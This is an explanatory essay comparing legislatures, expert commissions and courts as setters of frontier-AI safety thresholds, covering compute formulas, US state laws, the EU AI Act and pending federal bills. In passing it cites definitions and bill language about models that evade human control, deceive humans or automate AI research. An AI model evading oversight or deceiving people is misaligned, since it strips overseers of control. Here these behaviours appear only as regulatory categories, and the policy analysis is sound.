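# Who should set technical safety thresholds for frontier AI: courts, expert commissions or legislatures

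## What a safety threshold is and who sets those in force today

A safety threshold is a limit that determines which AI systems a law covers, or how much danger the law allows from them. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that are among the most capable of their time. Lawmakers single them out because a model that can write software and discuss biology with anyone who asks might also help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and because a model might one day act outside its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act also has rules for them. Each of these laws includes a numerical threshold. People disagree about whether the numbers are right and about who should choose them: an elected legislature, a commission of appointed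 specialists, or judges working case by case.

The word "threshold" is used for two different things. A *coverage threshold* determines which models or companies a law applies to. A developer that crosses one has done nothing wrong, but it takes on duties that other developers don't have. An *acceptability threshold* sets how much risk is tolerable, or when a developer may not train, use or release a model. Road rules use weight for both kinds of threshold. A lorry above a certain weight needs a driver with a special licence, and a bridge may be closed to lorries above a certain weight.

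Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A compute threshold counts the calculations used to train a model. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how large a harm may be. Older industries have numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The paper found that frontier AI companies had capability thresholds in mid-2024 but no clear limits of this sort.

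### From computing power to danger

Performing many calculations is harmless in itself, but legislators count them as a stand-in for risk, which is much harder to write into a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

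The appeal of compute is practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early on whether the law will apply, and other people can check the figure afterwards. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, gives an approximation that works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the developer trains it on. The six is there because, for each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and get a prediction, and roughly four more to work backwards and adjust the parameters.

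Take a model with 600 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a hair over 10^26, which is the line in all three state laws. If the developer stops at 27 trillion tokens, the total is about 9.7 × 10^25 and the model falls outside all three, although it would be hard to tell the two versions apart in use. Both versions are about ten times over the European line of 10^25. (The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many current models use only a fraction of them at a time, and for those the total parameter count gives too high an answer.)

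A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The annex does this for one model trained on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming 989 trillion operations a second at 50% utilisation. On those figures, the 28-trillion-token run above would take about 57 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for a little over three months, so no developer would do it by accident.

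Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The European Commission generally counts the compute a developer uses to generate its own training data, including data it discards. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing or failed experiments does not. The estimate may also be off by 30% in either direction, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it.

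The American threshold of 10^26, which appears in three statutes, began as a placeholder in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It was meant to apply until the Commerce Department could write something more detailed. President Trump later rescinded the order, but the statutes still use the number. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order, and she sees "no strong technical basis" for it.

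Capable models can fall below a compute threshold for several reasons, most of which Maldonado lists. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The European count leaves out the compute used to train the large model. New York's act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, after training is over.

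The threshold also covers too many models over time. Grok 3 was the first model over 10^26, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold has the same problem. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the category should stay small, but a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology advances. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement hosted on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

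Despite these objections, not everyone wants to give up on compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the month of his veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It says policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the value.

Two models with identical capabilities can pose very different risks, depending on who can use them, what safeguards the developer has added, and what a malicious person could have found out anyway. Executive Order 14110 deliberately disregarded safeguards, so a dangerous enough model met its definition however well the developer had protected it against misuse. The state laws take some account of circumstances. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form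 from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a model does not add to the risk just by repeating alarming information from a textbook.

Nobody can reliably measure AI risk directly, though doing so would in principle be better than using proxies. Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates "highly unreliable" in 2024, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes a field without stable scientific consensus. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable, tracing the pathways by which a model could cause that much harm, and then working out which capabilities it would need to do so. Those capabilities would trigger extra safety measures. Compute serves only as an initial filter for choosing which models to test.

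The steps of this procedure require different skills. A developer's finance department could probably count the FLOP, but finding out whether a model can really help with a weapon takes specialists and a lot of testing. How much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a value judgment, and an expert's opinion on it is not obviously worth more than anyone else's. Koessler and colleagues say regulators are the most legitimate people to make that judgment, but encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

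### The bodies and the tasks

A legislature writes thresholds into statutes. An expert commission is a body of appointed specialists, inside or outside a government department, that makes or proposes general rules. In the United States, a commission can usually make binding rules only if a legislature has delegated that power to it, which is why lawyers sometimes call the power quasi-legislative. In rulemaking, an American agency typically publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, and then issues a final regulation with the force of law. New York's act delegates this power on a modest scale, authorising an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations that implement the act.

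Courts make law as a by-product of settling disputes. If a court holds a developer liable for carelessness, other developers learn something about how careful they have to be.

Thresholds involve separate jobs, and different bodies may be best at each. Somebody has to write the standard, which means fixing the line, and somebody has to apply it by deciding whether a particular case crosses that line. Somebody may also have to review whether those who wrote or applied the standard acted lawfully. In Illinois, the legislature wrote the standard by setting the compute threshold at 10^26. The developer is the first to apply it, when it estimates its own compute. If the attorney general sues for a penalty and the developer denies that the act covers its model, a court applies the threshold again. If the developer argues that the state had no constitutional power to pass the act, the court reviews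 the statute, and can do so without deciding whether 10^26 was a sensible choice. A body can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another; for example, a judge who doesn't know how to choose a compute threshold can still see that 1.3 × 10^26 is above the one in the act.

"Standard" also has a narrower meaning in law, as the opposite of a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, is the best-known economic treatment of the distinction. The content of a rule is fixed in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a judge or jury decides after the fact what counts as unreasonable. "More than 10^26 operations" is therefore a rule, while "due care", which the California and New York legislatures mention in their findings, is a standard.

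Kaplow's argument was largely about cost. A rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to do the research beforehand. But it costs less to follow, because people subject to a standard have to guess how a court will apply it, or pay a lawyer to guess. Rules are therefore worth the expense when the same situation comes up often. Only a few companies train frontier models, and no two models raise quite the same problems, which by Kaplow's argument favours standards. But a company about to spend heavily on a training run wants to know beforehand whether a law applies to it, and for that it needs a rule.

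### Who sets what in December 2026

The state laws are nearly copies of one another, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as built on the same template. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

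*California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to these large developers. The statute itself sets both figures, and a state department can only recommend changes to them.

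The laws are much less definite about acceptable risk, and none of them names a level at which a developer must hold a model back. Each requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to spot dangerous capabilities. The developer must comply with its own framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, penalties for breaking it are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same penalties. A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, but after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

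Illinois goes further than the other two. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, which is a real check on whether companies do what they have promised. But the act does not require an opinion on whether the thresholds in that framework are set at the right level.

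The European rules are more flexible about which models they cover. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose "systemic risk". Maldonado notes that the developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold itself.

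In Europe, too, developers decide what risk is acceptable. The main guidance is a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories agree in Commitment 4 to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must set the criteria in advance, so that a company cannot quietly loosen them when a release date is near. The Commission's AI Office can assess whether signatories comply.

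Companies were setting thresholds of this kind before any of these laws applied. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Koessler and colleagues discuss an early example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties particular capabilities to particular safety measures. The state laws made this practice compulsory for the largest developers but still let them choose their own thresholds.

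The newest arrangement is a voluntary federal one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies involved signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards would normally govern how a company checks itself, and it is not yet clear whether these will also set a limit on acceptable risk.

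| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Coverage line and who set it | Acceptability line and who sets it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue; legislature | Capability thresholds in the developer's framework; developer | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same figures; legislature | Same; developer | New York State Senate |
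| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same figures; legislature | Same, with a yearly outside audit of compliance; developer | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; EU legislature, amendable by the Commission | Risk criteria fixed in advance; developers that sign the code | European Commission, Future of Life Institute |
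| Companies' own frameworks | Voluntary, except where the laws above require them | Each company's own models; developer | Mostly capability thresholds; developer | Koessler and colleagues |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies that sign | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Reuters |

The states' definition of catastrophic risk comes closest to an exception. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, where a model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This is only part of a risk threshold, because the legislatures put a number on the size of the harm but not on its likelihood. They required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", whereas the aviation rule specifies one in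 a billion. The definition also doesn't forbid anything on its own. It determines which dangers a developer's framework has to address, and the developer decides how much of each it will accept.

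## The case for legislatures

Under current laws, developers decide how much risk from their own models is acceptable. One argument for taking that decision away from them is that other people bear the risk. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of those who fall ill will never have dealt with the company that built it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said in September that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

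Experts can't settle the matter either. Suppose testers agreed (they currently don't) that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed a thousand people, and that it would also bring a cancer drug to market two years early. A biologist could check both claims, but she couldn't determine from her training whether the trade was worth making. Legislators have no special insight into that question, but they have a mandate, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. Voters seem to care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which a majority said that AI and data centers had mattered a lot when they decided how to vote.

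The best argument for legislatures supports having them write thresholds that settle a value judgment, but they have mostly declined to do so. They have instead written an exact figure for a technical proxy into statute and left the value judgment to the companies.

Statutes are also harder to overturn in court than regulations. A company can challenge a regulation by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or failed to explain its decision. None of these arguments works against a statute, so a challenger must rely mainly on constitutional arguments or, against a state law, the argument that federal law overrides it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that statutes are much harder to enact than regulations, but more likely to survive a legal challenge and more democratically legitimate.

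The third argument is that legislated thresholds limit official discretion. If an official may decide case by case that a model is too dangerous, a company has reason to stay friendly with the official. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations leaves less room for this, because both can calculate whether a model crosses it. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, makes a libertarian version of this case for the Cato Institute. He wants any federal threshold for catastrophic risk to be readable, largely objective and clear-cut, with a hearing before a judge as well. His example comes from a draft by Anthropic, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, the same figures as in the state laws.

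This line is about as clear as a law can be when applied to something that has already happened. It is much less clear before a model's release, when an official has to forecast how likely the model is to cause a disaster of that size. Two honest experts might give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The number settles how large a harm counts but leaves its probability entirely to the official's judgment, and most of the disagreement is about probability. A legislature could also set a maximum probability, as aviation regulators have, but then somebody would need a way to measure it.

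### How tightly lawmakers hold the pen

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check. The legislature can choose whether to act on the recommendations.

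SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have divided control of its thresholds between a state agency and the legislature. *Legal Considerations* says that the final version would have let the agency replace the compute threshold of 10^26 operations from 2027 onwards. But the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million, and only the legislature could have changed that minimum.

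Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Its initial threshold is also 10^26. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by rule, but the rule takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it is "enacted into law". Such a resolution must pass both houses and go to the president for signature, just as a bill does. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and gives the resolution no fast track, so Congress could leave a proposal without a vote. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the approval requirement as lawmakers reserving the right to adjust the threshold themselves as algorithms improve.

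The bill is strict about the definition but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. A developer above the threshold must take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and it may not deploy the model unless it complies. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that did terribly in the tests. The Secretary would use the results to recommend standards and licensing rules, and Congress would decide whether to enact them.

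Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go furthest, with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Europe uses the same figure. Even under this bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would write the rules that end the pause. Companies would then need the department's approval before deployment.

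Sanders and Casar would keep a permanent ban in statute. Theirs is the only one of these designs in which elected lawmakers state outright which capabilities an AI system may not have. Their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and having the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

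Existing models already seem to have some of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers, two of the listed traits. Reason is a libertarian magazine, so its opposition was predictable, but its objection rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors' words, and it looks right. The sponsors might reply that they intend to stop the current generation of models, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI.

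The wording matters more because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that recklessness is enough for a criminal violation. A prosecutor and a jury would have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly". A statute limits officials' discretion much more with a plain number than with a list of adjectives.

### What happens to 10^26

A number in a statute stays put while the technology moves. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which is a little under a threefold fall each year. If it falls exactly threefold, a developer who wants the capability that 10^26 operations once bought will need, after t years:

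10^26 ÷ 3^t

After three years that is 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24.

The 10^26 figure is also about three years old, counting from President Biden's order. If it ever marked a particular level of danger, a training run can now reach that level with compute well below the European threshold, and even further below the American ones. Under the earlier hardware assumptions, an equivalent run today would take fewer than 1,000 chips for three months, instead of 25,000.

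This calculation is rough, because Epoch's estimate of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months and predates the spread of reasoning models. Over three years, 10^26 falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 even at the slowest rate in that range, and to about 7 × 10^23 at the fastest.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall, and it will cover more and more developers, eventually including university labs. If they want to cover only the handful of most advanced models, it has to rise, because the leading companies keep using more compute. A statute that specifies only "10^26" leaves unclear which purpose the legislature intended, and after a few years the threshold serves neither well.

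The drafters of SB 1047 tried both corrections in turn. The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations* explains this clause as a way to future-proof the bill against gains in efficiency. The clause was clever, but there was no 2024 model to use for the comparison, because none crossed the threshold until 2025.

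After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the drafters replaced the clause with the $100 million floor, which has the opposite effect. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of a run of a given size eventually falls below the floor. On the same hardware assumptions, the law would have stopped covering a run of 10^26 operations once the rental price of a chip fell below roughly $1.75 an hour.

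### Supercomputers and food colouring

Congress has set a compute threshold before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise the threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he reported it to Congress.

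President Clinton announced in July 1999 that the export limit would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but exporters had to wait six months, until January 2000, for the change to take effect. In the meantime, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old limit. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000. By 2002 the limit had reached 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original, and in 2006 the government stopped using the unit. The speed of a single machine had already become a poor measure, since a buyer could link many smaller computers together.

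The procedure for updating MTOPS limits was much more flexible than the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The president's new export limit took effect if Congress did nothing, whereas the Secretary's new threshold under the bill fails unless Congress acts, and Congress doesn't act on most proposals. However, an outdated export limit mostly inconvenienced computer companies, while an outdated AI threshold can also let dangerous models through. That gives lawmakers a better reason to update it, though the lobby asking them to do so is weaker.

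The Delaney Clause is a precedent for the other kind of threshold, which sets how much risk is acceptable. Congress set that level at zero when it added the clause to American food law in 1958. No additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The clause is close to what advocates of legislatures ask for, because elected representatives made the value judgment and worded it to leave officials no discretion.

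The Delaney Clause worked as written, and this became a problem as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of ever more substances. Officials began to find theoretical risks that were negligible in practice. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics under a matching clause for colour additives. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for one dye and 1 in 9 million for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were tiny but ruled that the statute allowed no exception for them. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court held the Environmental Protection Agency to the same rule for pesticides in processed food.

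In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, 38 years after passing it and four years after a court ruled that the EPA could not make exceptions to it. The EPA now applies a new test to residues, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The clause still governs other additives, and the FDA relied on it in January 2025 when it withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food.

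Elected politicians both set the rule and changed it, so one can read this history as a success for democracy. But the change took decades, and during that time the officials who understood the evidence best could not act on it. The list of banned traits in the Sanders–Casar bill carries a similar risk. The test is whether a system displays a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as a capacity to deceive humans, and better testing will probably find that capacity in more and more models.

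### Ways to keep a statute current

LawAI, a legal think tank, told the drafters of California's frontier AI report that some threshold is necessary but that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete". It concluded that quick, regular and easy updating should be a core aim of the design. A legislature that wants to keep setting the threshold itself can try to achieve this in a few ways.

Scheduled review is the mildest way to keep a statutory threshold current. SB 53's annual report will at least make it embarrassing for the legislature to keep a poorly chosen threshold, and it gives a sympathetic lawmaker something to put in a bill, but the threshold won't change until the legislature passes one. Review therefore works best where the legislature is already inclined to act. State legislatures can act quickly, as New York did when it amended its RAISE Act about three months after the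 governor first signed it. But that amendment made the compute threshold easier to avoid by no longer covering distilled models.

A sunset clause has more force because the law expires unless lawmakers vote again. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is a long time for a compute threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 5 × 10^22 by the end, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The rate may not hold for that long, but a sunset meant to keep the threshold current would have to come every two years or so. It would also help anyone who prefers no law at all, since they would only have to delay a vote until the law expired.

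Legislatures could avoid the vote by indexing the threshold. They already tie tax brackets and pensions to inflation, and a statute could similarly divide its compute threshold by some measure of progress each January. On paper this is the most attractive of the three options, but it needs an official statistic, and AI has no equivalent of the consumer price index. After three years, thresholds indexed to the two ends of Epoch's range would differ by a factor of 25. Whoever compiled the index would in effect be setting the threshold, and companies would lobby them.

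An index could instead follow rank, so that the law covered, for example, the ten models with the most training compute. That would keep the category small without new legislation. But a developer wouldn't know whether its model was in the top ten until it had seen what its rivals built, and the main attraction of a compute threshold was that developers could know in advance whether the law covered them. Revenue thresholds, like the $500 million in the state laws, are much easier to index because they can be adjusted with ordinary price statistics.

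None of these methods works when the *kind* of thing worth measuring changes, as with the shift of computing from training to use. Somebody then has to write a new definition. *Legal Considerations* suggests that Congress could put a basic definition in the statute and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. This is sensible, but it implies that the legislature should not do the technical part alone.

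### Advice, time and votes

Legislators could know more about technology than they do. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies for its committees, until it defunded the office in 1995. Other congressional bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, now do some of that work. In September 2026, after a departing Anthropic researcher's warning went viral, the policy adviser Sam Silverman called it the "first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher", in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He was presumably exaggerating, but his remark still suggests that politicians have had too little contact with researchers.

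A legislature can fix a shortage of expertise with money and subpoenas. Some members of Congress already have technical knowledge. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. At least two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Congress can also compel testimony. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours much stricter rules, suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training and with how much compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal program would go further, since its stated purpose is to supply Congress with test data.

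Time is harder for legislatures to find. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of an AI package in June 2026, but broke it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for frontier models were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Obernolte, whose party controlled the chamber, called the process "frustratingly slow."

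The new Congress sits from January 2027, with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills from the old Congress lapse, so Sanders, Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce theirs. Most of these bills will need more than a majority. Wiblin puts the thresholds at 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would still need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

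The first of these looks achievable, as several Republican senators already want legislation. The veto is a bigger obstacle. President Trump rejected calls for more federal AI regulation on 14 September, saying the government already had enough authority, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Londoño expects the threat of a veto to produce lighter rules. The veto would also affect later revisions. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill were already law, a president who disliked a new definition could veto the resolution approving it and leave the threshold at 10^26.

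Smaller efforts may do better than the large bills. Casar now proposes a "skinny bill" that covers only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it could attract Republicans. Wiblin points to must-pass legislation such as the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily refuse to sign. The 2,000 MTOPS limit became law this way. Democrats have yet to agree on who would handle AI, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

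Wiblin doubts that Congress will pass strong limits until some incident frightens it. He expects that the typical legislator in the debate will then know less about AI than those who work on it now, that the public will want something simple, and that the slogan will probably be "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants people to draft good legislation in advance. Otherwise Congress would have to define superintelligence in the days or weeks after a disaster, and it might keep that definition for decades, as it did with the Delaney Clause.

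## The case for expert commissions

A legislature that writes its AI law in the week after a disaster will need technical work done beforehand. Expert commissions exist to do that work. Their staff follow one subject full time, and a commission can change a rule without winning a majority in two chambers.

Much of the case rests on access to information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) observes that company employees bound to secrecy may be the only people who could answer some basic questions about frontier models. Researchers can't rebuild the largest models in a university lab to study them the way they can buy a car and take it apart. A congressional committee can subpoena a company, but it gets one set of documents, and the staff who read them soon move on to other work. A commission can inspect companies continuously, keep what it learns confidential,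 and compare test results across developers.

Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments start with a minimal register. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and what data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Hadfield hopes the register would give officials the expertise that any later agency would need. The three suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government couldn't see what companies were building beyond that point. Compute works well as a threshold for registration because no one has to claim that danger begins at a particular amount.

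Speed is a weaker advantage than it first appears. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average. That is slow for AI, though much faster than the 38 years Congress took to fix the Delaney Clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that a regulator could easily keep a model-based threshold current, even with full power to change it. They propose regulating large developers as companies, whatever models they build. This would help with coverage, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk the companies may accept.

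Public comment slows agencies down, but it is one of the better reasons to have them set thresholds. A biologist or a rival company can challenge a proposed threshold before it takes effect, and the agency has to answer serious objections in writing or risk losing in court. Legislators have no such duty. Under the state laws, a developer that loosens its own framework must publish a justification, but it doesn't have to respond to critics.

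A commission can also apply one rule to every developer. At present, one company may release a model with a capability that another treats as a reason to hold back, and the more cautious company loses customers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. A common threshold would reduce the commercial disadvantage of caution, because competitors would have to be equally cautious.

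### Are regulators the legitimate choice?

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They are comparing regulators with companies, which have money at stake, so the claim doesn't show that a regulator is a better choice than an elected legislature. They also argue that setting a threshold in advance prevents motivated reasoning, in which a company decides a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate for a model it wants to release. This argument favours having an outsider set the threshold.

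The paper identifies three trade-offs that anyone setting a risk threshold faces: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Specialists can say a lot about how uncertain the estimates are, but they have no special authority on the other questions. The paper mentions public consultation as one way to involve other people. Consultation gives a regulator some legitimacy, but less than an election does, because most people who comment have a professional reason to do so.

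Since 2024, many participants in the debate have come to agree that companies shouldn't set these limits alone. ARI wants developers to inform the rules but insists that a government body have final authority over them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency covering AI safety, competition and data protection. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write risk-based standards for models capable of catastrophic harm.

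Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future (reported in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). If they are right, a commission will apply any risk threshold badly, but so will a legislature or a court. Their argument therefore supports wide safety margins, or an outright ban, more than it supports choosing a different institution.

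### A board in Sacramento and a panel in Brussels

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one specialist each in AI safety, critical-infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each.

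This was a sensible way to stop one interest from controlling the threshold, since the industry was guaranteed only one of the nine votes. But that threshold only determined which models the bill covered. The bill left acceptable risk to a requirement that developers take "reasonable care", and courts would have had to decide what that meant.

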